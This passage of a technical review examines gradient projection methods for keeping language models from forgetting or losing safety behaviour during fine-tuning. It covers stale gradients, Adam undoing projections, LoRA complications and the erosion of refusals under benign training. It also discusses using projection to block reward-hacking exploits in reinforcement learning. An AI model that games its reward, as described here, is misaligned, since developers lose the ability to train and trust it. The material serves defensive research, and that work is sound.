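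After eight such steps the weights are $(1, 0.8)$ and the loss has risen from 0.5 to 0.82. The true gradient after $j$ steps is $(1, 0.1j)$, and its dot product with the next step is $0.01j$. So every step from the second on raises the loss to first order, even though it is orthogonal to the stored gradient.

The trainer now refreshes the stored gradient to $(1, 0.8)$, and the next block of steps runs at right angles to it. If each step is $a$ times as long as the stored gradient, a block of $r$ steps between refreshes multiplies the loss by $1 + r^2a^2$. With $a = 0.1$, eighty steps raise the loss about 2.2-fold if the trainer refreshes every step ($1.01^{80} \approx 2.2$) and about 140-fold if it refreshes every eight steps ($1.64^{10} \approx 140$).

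Part of that gap arises because the steps get longer as the stored gradient grows. If every step has a length of 0.1, the loss after eighty steps is 1.8 times its starting value with a refresh every step, 7.4 times with a refresh every eight steps, and 65 times with no refresh. The loss rises even with a refresh every step because it is constant along circles around the origin, and a straight step that starts along a circle ends slightly outside it.

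In a second version of the example, the correct answer's score exceeds the wrong one's by $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which is 0.5 at the start. Eight steps of $(0, 0.2)$ bring the difference to −0.78, so the wrong answer now scores higher, even though every step's dot product with the stored gradients is again zero. Both examples show what the constraint allows, but an actual optimizer might not move in these directions.

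### Measured staleness in language models

To find out how large the terms are in practice, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to label film reviews with arbitrary codes. Over 128 steps, they projected each weight change against the loss gradient on 12 or 48 old examples, and recomputed that gradient every step or every eight steps. They measured the loss on 12 other old examples. The averages for Mistral over eight runs were:

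| Probes and refresh | Cached constraint | Probe mismatch | Staleness | Remainder | Total change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | +0.42 | −0.04 | +0.84 | +0.33 | +1.56 |
| 12 probes, every 8 steps | −2.10 | +0.33 | +1.94 | +0.47 | +0.64 |
| 12 probes, every step | −0.52 | +0.46 | 0 | +0.33 | +0.27 |
| 48 probes, every 8 steps | −0.94 | +0.23 | +0.87 | +0.28 | +0.45 |
| 48 probes, every step | −0.60 | +0.24 | 0 | +0.34 | −0.02 |

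A trainer using only the stored gradients in the second row would have expected the loss to fall by 2.10. Staleness cancelled almost all of the expected fall, and the loss rose.

One step from another Mistral run shows how quickly a stored gradient can become outdated. At step 32, projection cut the stored gradient's dot product with the update from 0.0084 to almost zero, but the gradient on the same probe examples at the current weights had a dot product of 0.113 with that update. By the end of training, the model had lost all 23 of the old answers it used to get right. Across many runs, the researchers sampled 609 steps on which projection had changed the update, and 505 of them still raised the probe loss to first order. They took these samples seven steps after a refresh, when the stored gradient was oldest, so projection probably worked better on a typical step.

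A more controlled test compared a seven-step-old gradient with a fresh one, using the same starting weights and the same proposed update. The immediate change in Mistral's loss was about 0.013 lower with the fresh gradient, for either number of probes. For Qwen the difference was indistinguishable from zero, but Qwen hardly forgot anything even without projection.

Mistral lost its old answers mainly for reasons other than staleness. With 48 probes and a refresh every step, the loss on the 12 measured examples barely changed, but the loss on a broader set of old examples rose by 0.32, and the model still lost about 96% of its correct answers. Individual answers can also fail while the average loss stays level, because a generated answer is preserved only if each of its tokens remains the most probable one. All of these runs also applied the projection after Adam, which is the less effective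 order.

Replay did much better, keeping 98% of the answers, although its staleness term was +3.74, larger than in any row of the table. It succeeded because it also trains on the old examples, which brings the old loss back down. A projection is only meant to keep each new step from raising that loss. In the example with circles, the loss still grows by 1% per step even when the projection is refreshed every step. Shrinking the weights by about 0.5% per step would cancel that growth, so a small correction that pulls the weights back may help more than a more exact projection.

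### Other evidence that directions move

Gradients in other models also change direction quickly. *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026) tracked the eight leading gradient directions of one layer while Llama-3-8B trained on mathematics problems. Within 50 steps, the directions had changed so much that many of the later sets had little in common with one another. These were gradients of the new task, and some of the variation may come from differences between training batches. A probe gradient computed on fixed examples might therefore change direction more slowly.

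Depth seems to make the problem worse. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, tried to predict forgetting in small networks from the curvature of the old loss, measured before the new training began. The predictions correlated with actual forgetting at about 0.93 to 0.95 in shallow networks, but only 0.2 to 0.4 in deeper ones. Width appears to help. Bennani and colleagues found that wider networks trained with orthogonal gradient descent forgot fewer of the examples stored in the method's memory.

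Protecting outdated directions can also leave too few dimensions for new learning. Störk simulated a series of tasks whose features rotated slowly in a 60-dimensional space. A method that kept every old subspace treated each rotated copy as new, until it had protected all 60 dimensions and could learn nothing more. A method that kept a running estimate of the current subspace protected about four dimensions and left 93% of the space free.

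### A theory of alignment collapse

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that null-space projections and similar defenses fail because of the geometry of gradient descent. They address why harmless fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals. This is puzzling because, if safety depends on few directions among billions, training on an unrelated task should hardly move the weights along them.

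The theory defines alignment loss as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers. It assumes that the original model already gives those answers with exactly the right probabilities, so the gradient of the alignment loss is zero at the start. For a small displacement $\Delta$ from the original weights, the loss is then about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\, \Delta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each weight change alters the model's answer probabilities. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $\nabla g$ its matrix of second derivatives, both at the original weights. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

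1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few leading directions of $F$ have strengths of at least $\lambda$, and all the others together add up to almost nothing. Let $P$ be the projection onto those leading directions.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient starts almost at a right angle to them, so $\lVert P g \rVert \le \varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the fine-tuning gradient turns toward the sensitive directions at a rate of at least $\gamma$, meaning that $\lVert F^{1/2} P\, \nabla g\, g \rVert \ge \gamma$.

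Under ordinary training with very small steps, the displacement after time $t$ is

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\, g + \text{terms of order } t^3$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, but the second term has one, so the weights drift into that subspace in proportion to $t^2$. Alignment loss grows with the square of that drift, so it grows with $t^4$.

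Suppose the alignment loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2$, the fine-tuning loss is $-w_2 + w_1w_2$, and both weights start at zero. The first step changes only $w_2$, which has no effect on the alignment loss. But as $w_2$ grows, the fine-tuning gradient gains a component along $w_1$. After time $t$, the weights are about $(-t^2/2,\, t)$ and the alignment loss is about $t^4/8$. Doubling the training time multiplies the alignment loss by about 16, so safety can look stable and then fail rapidly.

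### Does the theorem cover projected training?

The drift theorem of Springer and colleagues assumes that the weights follow the fine-tuning gradient with no constraint, so it doesn't cover a run that a trainer keeps orthogonal, only one that happens to start that way. In the example, a projection that removes the first entry of every step holds $w_1$ at zero, while changes to $w_2$ continue to improve performance on the new task. More generally, removing each step's component in a fixed sensitive subspace keeps the total movement in that subspace at exactly zero, however strong the curvature coupling is, so the theorem's lower bound on that movement can't hold.

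In theory, the protection lasts if the projection uses up-to-date directions. Störk proves that the old loss stays exactly constant, in any architecture, if the weights move continuously and always in a direction that leaves the outputs on the old data unchanged. Finding these directions requires output gradients or an equivalent, because the gradient of the average alignment loss is zero at the original weights. With steps of finite length, the old loss can change because the remainder term returns.

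A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move. Let the alignment loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2 - 1)^2$, which is zero on the unit circle, and start at $(1, 0)$. The sensitive direction there is $(1, 0)$, but it rotates as the weights go around the circle. Suppose the fine-tuning loss falls steadily with the angle, so that ordinary training follows the circle. All three conditions hold, with $\gamma = 2$, and the weights drift by about $t^2/2$ along the original sensitive direction, as the theorem predicts, yet the alignment loss stays at zero. A projection fixed at the start would instead keep the weights on the line $w_1 = 1$, which takes them off the circle and raises the alignment loss.

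| Alignment loss after a short time $t$ | Ordinary training | Projection fixed at the start | Projection updated continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive direction stays put | $t^4/8$ | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive direction turns with the path | 0 | $t^4/2$ | 0 |

The circle also contradicts the main form of the quartic law, since it meets the law's conditions and loses no alignment. The proof has a gap because it subtracts an error term of order $t^3$ from a term of order $t^4$, and for small $t$ the error term is larger. An appendix on rotating subspaces also requires the coupling to outweigh the rotation, which excludes the circle, but its proof subtracts the same error term. The law may still describe many real runs, but the argument doesn't establish that collapse is inevitable.

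A projection can stop protecting the model as the weights move. Springer and colleagues write that drift returns "unless projections are continuously updated", which agrees with the table's second row. But their claim that null-space methods "address only the initial snapshot" is too broad, because many of these methods project at every step, even if they compute the subspace only once. Experiments are needed to measure how fast that subspace becomes outdated.

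### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory, but not whether the protection lasts as the weights move. For each weight matrix, they first compressed the gradients on 100 safe answers to 4,096 numbers each, then estimated $F$ from them. The strengths of $F$'s directions fell off steeply, as the first condition requires. However, 100 gradients can produce at most 100 directions with nonzero strength, so most of the 4,096 strengths would have been zero in any model.

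They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another language model score the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 dangerous requests from 1 to 5. Full fine-tuning on 100 grade-school mathematics problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38. Bad medical advice raised Qwen's score to 3.86 and Llama's to 3.65. The researchers conclude that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama scored 1.10, slightly below its original 1.11, after LoRA fine-tuning on either the mathematics problems or a dialogue-summary dataset.

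They compared these scores with an overlap score, the size of the final weight change as measured by $F$. With full fine-tuning, overlap separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had selected because training on them damages safety. With LoRA, the scores had no clear relationship to overlap. The overlap score depends only on where training ended, so it can't distinguish slow drift from a gradient that overlapped with the sensitive directions all along. The researchers did not measure the coupling $\gamma$, plot alignment loss against time, or train with a null-space projection.

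### A fixed subspace that held

The best evidence that a subspace fixed at the start can last comes from a method that protects the weights themselves. *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) computes the SVD of each weight matrix before training, then removes from every applied update any component that reads from or writes to the leading 99% of that matrix's directions. The total change stays in the remaining 1%, so each layer treats inputs along the protected directions exactly as the original did. This holds for steps of any size, and the protected directions remain valid throughout training because they are defined by the original weights rather than by a gradient that changes.

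When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 45,000 supervised science examples, it lost more and more of its earlier abilities under ordinary training. With the projection, those abilities stayed level and the model also learned the new task better. With the fixed version of the projection, the model lost about one percentage point on general benchmarks, averaged over four subjects.

Recomputing the subspace every ten steps slightly weakened the protection, by another three to five points, though the model learned more. Recomputing a probe gradient updates how to protect the same examples, whereas recomputing this kind of subspace shifts protection to the leading directions of the current weights. A direction that mattered to the original model can therefore lose its protection.

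A subspace computed at the start also can't protect what the model learns later. OPLoRA protects the leading directions of the original weights during LoRA training. Ma and colleagues tested it on three tasks in a row, and the protected directions stayed unchanged to within rounding error. But by the end of the third task, accuracy had fallen from 86% to 74% on news classification and from 93% to 70% on sentiment, averaged over two runs.

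### Long reinforcement learning runs

All of these experiments used supervised training or self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own rewritten answers. The claims below about reinforcement learning are inferences.

If the step length and the refresh interval stay the same, the upper bound on the damage from curvature and staleness grows in proportion to the number of steps. To keep the same bound over a run ten times as long, a trainer would have to refresh ten times as often or shorten the steps by a factor of about three. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because it tends to keep a model close to where it started. Chavan and colleagues cite findings that reinforcement learning updates mostly avoid the leading directions of the weights, so a subspace based on those directions should stay accurate for longer.

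The gradient of an exploit may change much faster. In Fel and colleagues' number-puzzle experiment, cheating took over within ten updates. A trainer who refreshed every eight steps would have recomputed the direction only once in that time. Refreshing at every step seems practical because reinforcement learning already processes many answers per update. If a step trains on 1,024 answers, 48 probes of similar length add about 5% to the gradient computation.

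Small errors in direction also cost more here, because under a steady reward for cheating they add up, as explained earlier, instead of partly cancelling. Störk calculates the effect of random gradient noise when the protected directions are off by an angle $\epsilon$. The expected rise in old loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 \sigma^2\, t\, k \sin^2 \epsilon$$

after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $k$ protected directions. Against a constant push toward an exploit, a projection with an error of 10 degrees would let through about 3% of the push at each step, so 10,000 steps would move the weights as far toward the exploit as 300 unprotected ones.

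The slow start that Springer and colleagues predict probably doesn't apply to reward hacking. It requires a training gradient that begins at a right angle to the sensitive directions, but rewarding an exploit pushes the model directly toward it as soon as the model samples one. The theory better fits unintended side effects, such as the gradual loss of refusals during training on benign mathematics problems.

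As the model changes, it may begin to write exploits that differ from the stored probe examples. The mismatch term would then grow even if the trainer recomputed the gradient at every step, because the gradient would still come from the old examples. New examples would help, but if the projection works, the model will produce few new exploits to collect.

A trainer can measure the probes' log-probability during the run, which captures the combined effect of stale gradients and curvature and requires no gradient computation. If the log-probability has risen, the trainer can require the next steps to lower it. This adds to projection the kind of correction that replay provides in supervised training.

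## Does the optimizer undo the projection?

Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimizers turn a gradient into a weight change that usually points in a somewhat different direction. So even if the gradient is exactly orthogonal to a protected direction, the weights can still move along it.

### Adam's two running averages

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square:

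$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

It then changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

All operations work entry by entry. The hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the usual settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m$ reflects roughly the last ten steps and $v$ roughly the last thousand. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ makes step sizes similar across weights, whether their gradients are typically large or small.

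The average $m$ does not undo the projection if the protected directions stay fixed, because an average of vectors orthogonal to a direction is also orthogonal to it. If the trainer refreshes the protected directions, $m$ still contains gradients from before the refresh, but their contribution fades within a few dozen steps.

Adam's division by the typical gradient size causes a more lasting problem. Suppose the protected direction is $(1, 1)$, the gradient of an old task's loss, and the projected gradient is $(1, -1)$, so their dot product is zero. If the typical gradient sizes $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are $(1, 0.5)$, Adam turns the projected gradient into $(1, -2)$, whose dot product with $(1, 1)$ is −1. A step in the opposite direction then raises the old task's loss. With typical sizes of $(0.5, 1)$, Adam would produce $(2, -1)$ instead, and the step would lower that loss.

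Plain gradient descent avoids the problem because it multiplies the whole gradient by a single number. AdamW also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay is applied separately from the gradient, so projecting the gradient doesn't affect it.

### Forgotten Atari games and Adam-GP

Saha and Roy (2023) encountered this problem in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* when they moved from image classification to reinforcement learning. They point out that earlier projection methods, including orthogonal gradient descent and gradient projection memory (GPM), used plain gradient descent. Their method, scaled gradient projection (SGP), is a variant of GPM that shrinks the gradient along each stored direction by an amount that depends on the direction's singular value, whereas GPM removes the gradient there entirely.

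The researchers trained an agent on Atari games one after another, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 10 million steps per game. In a test with three games, they passed the projected gradients to the Adam optimizer. With either GPM or SGP, the agent forgot each game as it learned the next. Its total score, scaled so that each mastered game counts as 1, would have risen to 3 if it had retained all three games. The score stayed around 1, as it did for an agent trained without either method.

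Their fix, Adam-GP, applies the projection after Adam instead of before it. Adam computes both averages from the full gradient, and the algorithm then projects Adam's output before updating the weights. If Adam's output is $(3, 2)$ and the protected direction is again $(1, 1)$, Adam-GP applies the update $(0.5, -0.5)$, which is exactly orthogonal to the protected direction.

With Adam-GP, the agent learned six games in sequence and largely retained them. Over the whole sequence, SGP accumulated 12% more reward than GPM and 36% more than a method that protects old games by freezing some bits in each weight. The order of operations can therefore determine whether projection works at all in reinforcement learning. But the experiment used a small image-processing network. It also did not test whether Adam-GP can block an exploit, because every game was a skill the researchers wanted to keep.

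### The attenuate-then-adapt conflict

Adam causes a different failure when the projection is only partial. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, study updates of the form

$$\tilde g = g - \alpha\, U U^\top g$$

where the columns of $U$ are the protected directions and $\alpha$ is the strength of protection. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the gradient along those directions, and setting it to 0.5 halves it.

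Suppose the protected direction is a single weight whose gradient is always 4. Adam divides the gradient by its typical recent size, also 4, and moves the weight by one learning rate. If the trainer halves the gradient to 2 to protect the weight, the typical size soon falls to 2 as well, so Adam again moves the weight by one learning rate and the protection is lost.

Hu and colleagues call this the attenuate-then-adapt conflict. In general, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha$ along the protected direction, so the effective learning rate there rises by a factor of

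$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

This cancels the reduction in the gradient. The formula is exact when the protected direction coincides with a single weight, and approximate otherwise. It implies that removing 99.9% of the gradient is no safer than removing half, because Adam magnifies the remaining 0.1% a thousandfold. To avoid this, the projection must remove the gradient completely or leave a remainder small enough for $\epsilon$ to matter. A slightly inaccurate protected subspace could leave a remainder large enough for Adam to magnify.

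The researchers tested the formula on a language model with 256 million weights. At a strength of 0.5, it predicts that the effective learning rate doubles, and they measured a factor of 2.14. Across eight strengths from 0.1 to 0.8, prediction and measurement agreed to within 8%.

Their repair feeds the projected gradient into $m$ and the original gradient into $v$. In the example with a single weight, Adam then divides 2 by 4 and takes half a step, as the trainer intended. They tried all four combinations of the two gradients in $m$ and $v$ on a sequence of eight text domains, such as news, scientific papers and programming questions. The forgetting score measures how far final performance on each domain falls below its best, so lower is better.

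| Gradient used for $m$ | Gradient used for $v$ | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 12.6 |
| Original | Projected | 12.1 |
| Projected | Projected | 11.0 |
| Projected | Original | 9.1 |

The usual practice, in the third row, loses more than half of the repair's benefit. Another experiment links this loss to the effective learning rate in the protected directions. When the researchers kept the usual practice but rescaled $v$ to bring that rate nearly back to normal, forgetting fell from 11.0 to 9.4.

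Two other results fit the theory less well. First, using the projected gradient only for $v$ should make forgetting worse than no protection, since it enlarges the steps along protected directions. The table shows a slight improvement, to 12.1, but an appendix gives 13.4 for what appears to be the same configuration. Second, gradient descent with momentum has no $v$, so the usual practice and the repair should be identical, yet forgetting still fell from 11.8 to 10.9 with the repair. Some of the repair's benefit under Adam may therefore have another cause.

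The repair also doesn't fix the original problem, because Adam still divides each entry after the projection. For example, a projected gradient of $(1, -1)$ can become $(1, -2)$. Adam-GP avoids both problems by projecting last.

The conflict also appeared when Hu and colleagues trained a larger model, Llama2-7B-chat, with LoRA. The usual practice raised the effective learning rate in protected directions by a factor of 1.62. The repair lowered forgetting from 13.2 to 10.5, but replaying 5% of the old data lowered it more, to 9.4.

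### When the tasks overlap

The usual practice did much worse on a harder sequence, in which about half of each new gradient's squared length lay inside the protected subspace. Forgetting was 13.2 without protection. Two established projection methods reduced it only to 12.5 and 12.8, and replaying 0.5% of the old data reduced it to 11.6. The method that reached 12.5 was Adam-NSCL. Hu and colleagues classify it as passing the projected gradient into both averages, but, as described earlier, it projects the weight change that Adam proposes, so this result is poor evidence about projecting last.

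The full version of the repair reached 9.4, but it also included an adaptive strength:

$$\alpha = 0.5\,(1 - \bar s)$$

Here $\bar s$ is a running average of the share of the gradient's squared length inside the protected subspace. When that share is about a half, $\alpha$ falls to about 0.25. The researchers separated the effects of the two changes:

| | Fixed strength | Adaptive strength |
|---|---|---|
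| Projected gradient in both averages | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Original gradient in $v$ | 14.1 | 9.4 |

At a fixed strength, repairing Adam's averages made forgetting worse than with no protection, so Adam can't be the main reason projection failed here. Weaker protection reduced forgetting with or without the repair, probably because the domains were similar enough that training on one also improved the others. In a separate test, forgetting without protection fell from 12.6 to 6.9 as the researchers mixed more of the old domain into the new one.

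This schedule would be dangerous if used to block an exploit, because a large share of the gradient inside the protected subspace would mean that the reward is pushing the model strongly toward the exploit. At a share of 0.9, the formula lowers $\alpha$ to 0.05 and lets almost all of that push through.

### How much of the weight change leaks

Chavan and colleagues measured the leak directly in a small controlled test. Their method, covered in the previous section, protects the leading 99% of each weight matrix's singular directions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 60 Adam steps on eight sentence completions, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". They then measured how much of the total weight change lay outside the allowed directions and how much the loss rose on four unrelated sentences.

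| What they projected | Weight change outside the allowed directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and the weight change | 0% | 3.28 |
| The weight change | 0% | 0.13 |

All four versions learned the completions almost perfectly. Projecting only the gradient let 69% of the change leak. Projecting only the weight change after Adam had computed it, the order Adam-GP uses, let none leak and did the least damage.

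The amount of leakage did not predict the damage, however. Projecting both the gradient and the weight change eliminated the leak but did over four times as much harm as projecting the gradient alone. Chavan and colleagues attribute this to steps of the wrong size. If Adam receives only the small part of the gradient that survives projection, $v$ becomes small and the division magnifies the steps. Hu and colleagues describe the same inflation, but here it occurs in the allowed directions. This inflation can't be the whole explanation, because projecting only the gradient gives Adam equally small inputs but did less harm. Perhaps the leak let that model fit the completions with less movement in the allowed directions.

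The exact figures probably depend on the setup. For a square weight matrix, only about one ten-thousandth of all possible changes are allowed, so even a slight rotation would push much of the step outside the allowed changes. With a method that protects fewer directions, less of the step should fall outside.

### The opposite result

Ma and colleagues compared the same two positions and found that projecting the gradient worked far better. They again trained Mistral-7B on the film-review codes, using LoRA and AdamW. At every step, they recomputed the loss gradient on 48 old examples covering facts, answer formats, other languages and arithmetic. Some runs used one constraint based on the average gradient, while others used a separate constraint for each of the four categories.

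The researchers measured how many old answers the model still produced exactly. The original test used 23 prompts, and a stricter one used 120 new prompts and required the model to stop at the right point. Mistral had answered all of these correctly before training. The results are averages over eight runs:

| Method | Original prompts | New prompts | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.43% | 3.65% | 92.40% |
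| One constraint, before Adam | 97.83% | 54.58% | 92.00% |
| One constraint, after Adam | 7.07% | 3.65% | 93.20% |
| Four constraints, before Adam | 96.74% | 77.40% | 89.01% |
| Four constraints, after Adam | 70.65% | 24.27% | 93.55% |
| Replay | 97.83% | 73.96% | 93.80% |

The runs that projected after Adam used the same order as Adam-GP. Adam computed its averages from the original gradient, and the trainer then projected the weight change. With one constraint, this order protected almost nothing.

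Projecting before Adam was less reliable than you would expect from the 97.83% figure. Across the eight runs with one constraint, the model still answered between 0% and 89% of new prompts correctly. Its average accuracy on the original prompts fell to 30% by step 16 and was only 37% at step 64, but recovered by the end. With four constraints, one run reached only 61% on the new task.

Replay, which added 228 old examples to the 2,048 new ones, was steadier, with accuracy on the original prompts above 91% at both of those checkpoints. But on two other tasks, replay lowered accuracy on the new prompts. It fell from 99% to 90% when the model learned to describe sentiment in full sentences, and from 98% to 75% when it learned to extract data into a fixed format.

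### A fixed subspace and a single half-space

The studies disagree partly because they protect different things. Saha and Roy, like Chavan and colleagues, protect a fixed subspace with many directions. Any movement into that subspace weakens the protection, so it makes sense to project last.

Ma and colleagues restrict weight changes to a half-space, the set of changes that satisfy a one-sided constraint. A single constraint limits movement in only one direction among millions, so the model can satisfy it exactly and still lose particular answers. This explains why projecting after Adam achieved so little. It also fits the improvement from 7% to 71% when they used four constraints instead of one.

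Projecting before Adam likely succeeds for a separate reason: projecting each gradient before averaging can improve the old task as well as prevent harm to it. Suppose two batches alternate, and the dot products of their gradients with the old gradient are −3 and +1. Their average is −1, so training hurts the old task. A one-sided projection of each batch changes the −3 to 0 and leaves the +1 unchanged, so the average becomes +0.5 and training improves the old task. If Adam averages the gradients first, a later projection changes −1 to 0, which only prevents the harm. With a fixed subspace and a two-sided projection, every dot product becomes zero, so this advantage disappears.

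Adam's division can add to the effect. To remove a conflict, a one-sided projection adds some multiple $\lambda$ of the old gradient $g_0$ to the new one. Ma and colleagues show in their analysis of replay that, if Adam multiplies each entry by a fixed positive number, collected in a diagonal matrix $P$, this addition changes the old loss by about

$$-\eta\,\lambda\; g_0^\top P\, g_0$$

compared with a step without it. The expression is always negative, so the addition always helps, and it can do more than cancel the conflict. Projecting before Adam can therefore act partly like replay.

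The measured losses support this explanation. When one constraint was applied before Adam, the average loss on held-out old examples over training was below its starting level in seven of the eight runs. When the constraint was applied after Adam, the average was above the starting level in all eight.

Projecting the gradient can also work for a fixed subspace. In separate runs, Ma and colleagues projected LoRA gradients away from a fixed subspace of old activations, and the model kept 79% of the original answers, compared with 3% without protection. The distinction between a subspace and a half-space therefore doesn't fully explain the results, and the studies differ in other ways too. Chavan and colleagues trained the full weights and measured average loss, while Ma and colleagues trained LoRA matrices and counted exact answers. Finding out which difference matters most would require testing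 both kinds of protection, before and after the optimizer, on the same model.

### LoRA matrices are not the model's weights

LoRA adds a second complication, because the optimizer changes the matrices $B$ and $A$, while the model's behavior depends on their product. When both matrices change, the layer's weights change by

$$\Delta W = \Delta B\,A + B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,\Delta A$$

Projecting $\Delta A$ controls only some of these terms. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, with $B = 1$ and $A = (1, 0)$, and the trainer wants to protect the layer's output on the input $(1, 1)$. LoRA's contribution to that output is 1. If $A$ changes by $(0.1, -0.1)$, which is orthogonal to the protected input, and $B$ changes by 0.1, the contribution becomes 1.1. The protection fails because the change in $B$ rescales $A$'s existing response to the protected input.

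Different pairs of matrices can also give the same product. Multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves the model unchanged but changes the effect of the next step. If $B$ and $A$ are single numbers, both equal to 1, raising each by 0.01 increases their product by about 2%. If they are 10 and 0.1, the same step increases it by about 10%. A projection measured in LoRA's coordinates therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

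Building the restriction into the layer protects a fixed subspace more dependably. OPLoRA places fixed projections on both sides of $BA$, so Adam can rescale the trainable entries without moving the weights into the protected subspace. However, OPLoRA doesn't control the size of the steps. When Chavan and colleagues gave OPLoRA the same 99% protection as their own method, it lost about eight points on general benchmarks, averaged over four subjects, while their method lost about one. OPLoRA also trains far fewer parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer.

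Probe gradients are easier to use with LoRA because gradients with respect to $B$ and $A$ reflect how the two matrices combine. The first-order blocking rule therefore applies directly to changes in $B$ and $A$.

### Choosing an order for reinforcement learning

For a fixed subspace, these results favor giving Adam the full gradient and then projecting the total weight change, including weight decay. For a single probe gradient, projecting the gradient before Adam preserved old behavior much better, but that result comes from supervised training of one model and depended on overcorrection. A developer blocking an exploit can't rely on the same effect, because a flawed reward keeps pushing the weights in one direction and few batches may push them the other way.

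A trainer could combine the methods by using the projected gradient for $m$ and the original gradient for $v$, then projecting the finished weight change to remove any remaining movement toward the exploit. The original gradient in $v$ should keep the steps from growing too large, and the final projection would enforce the constraint. This combination is inferred from the separate results, so a developer should compare it with simpler versions before relying on it.

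Rare exploits are a reason to avoid partial projection in particular. Suppose a weight's gradient has been close to zero for thousands of steps, and then a successful exploit produces one large gradient $G$. With Adam's usual settings, $m$ becomes $0.1G$ and $\sqrt{v}$ becomes about $0.032G$. Adam then moves the weight by about three times the learning rate, whatever the size of $G$, so a partial projection that halved $G$ would not make the step smaller.

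Whichever order the trainer chooses, they can easily check how the weights actually change by saving the LoRA matrices before each step, subtracting them from the updated matrices, and taking the dot product of the difference with $u$, the current gradient of the exploit's log-probability. If the dot product stays positive over many steps, training is still moving the model toward the exploit, even if every projected gradient was orthogonal to $u$.

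## What does projection cost in useful learning?

Removing part of an update can remove useful learning as well as harmful learning. Researchers in continual learning describe a trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (the ability to keep learning). A network that keeps all its old abilities can still be unable to learn new ones. Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, define plasticity as the share of avoidable loss that training removes within a fixed budget. If a network could lower its loss on a new task from 2.0 to 1.0, and a thousand steps bring it to 1.2, its plasticity for that task and budget is 80%.

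### Free directions run out

Gradient projection memory (GPM) adds protected directions to each layer after every task. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and each task adds 300 directions, 1,096 directions remain free after ten tasks, and a gradient pointing in a random direction would keep about 27% of its squared length. After thirteen tasks only 196 remain, too few for the next task's 300. Real gradients probably lose more than random ones, because a layer's gradient lies in the span of its inputs, and inputs from different tasks tend to share the same strong directions.

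When a new task reuses protected directions, the free space fills more slowly, but the new task can't learn along those directions. A two-sided projection also cancels any improvement that the new task would have brought to the old one.

### Looser projections

Saha and Roy argue that GPM is too strict because it protects weak directions as fully as strong ones. Their scaled gradient projection gives each direction an importance based on its singular value $\sigma_i$:

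$$\lambda_i = \frac{(\alpha + 1)\,\sigma_i}{\alpha\,\sigma_i + \sigma_{\max}}$$

The update for a new task keeps a fraction $1 - \lambda_i$ of the gradient along direction $i$. With $\alpha = 10$ and singular values of 10, 5 and 1, it keeps 0%, 8% and 45% of the gradient along the corresponding directions. Raising $\alpha$ brings the method closer to GPM.

The importances add up over tasks, to a maximum of 1. If a second task uses these three directions as strongly as the first, all three become fully blocked, so scaling only delays the loss of free space. Scaling would also be a weak defense against an exploit. If 8% of a constant push toward the exploit gets through at each step, twelve steps do about as much harm as one unprotected step, and Adam can cancel that reduction unless the trainer applies the projection after Adam.

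Trust region gradient projection, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2022, finds old tasks that correlate with the new one and rescales the old weights along the directions they share. A related method, FS-DGPM, adjusts the scaling during training using stored examples. Saha and Roy object that such methods either add a lot of training time or require keeping old data. When projection is used to block unwanted behavior, any rule that loosens protection when tasks overlap has the same danger as the adaptive strength described earlier, because a strong push toward the exploit would loosen the protection.

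Refreshing the protected subspace also allows more learning, but it weakens protection for the original model. If the model has already learned an exploit, a refresh may start protecting that exploit.

### Learning with 99% of directions protected

Chavan and colleagues' method protects 99% of each weight matrix's singular directions, and their results suggest that a large model can still learn well using the few that remain free. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on worked reasoning in four subjects, then measured accuracy in each subject and on five general benchmarks covering science, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

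| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | 99% protected | 99% protected, refreshed every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 60.2 | 77.6 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
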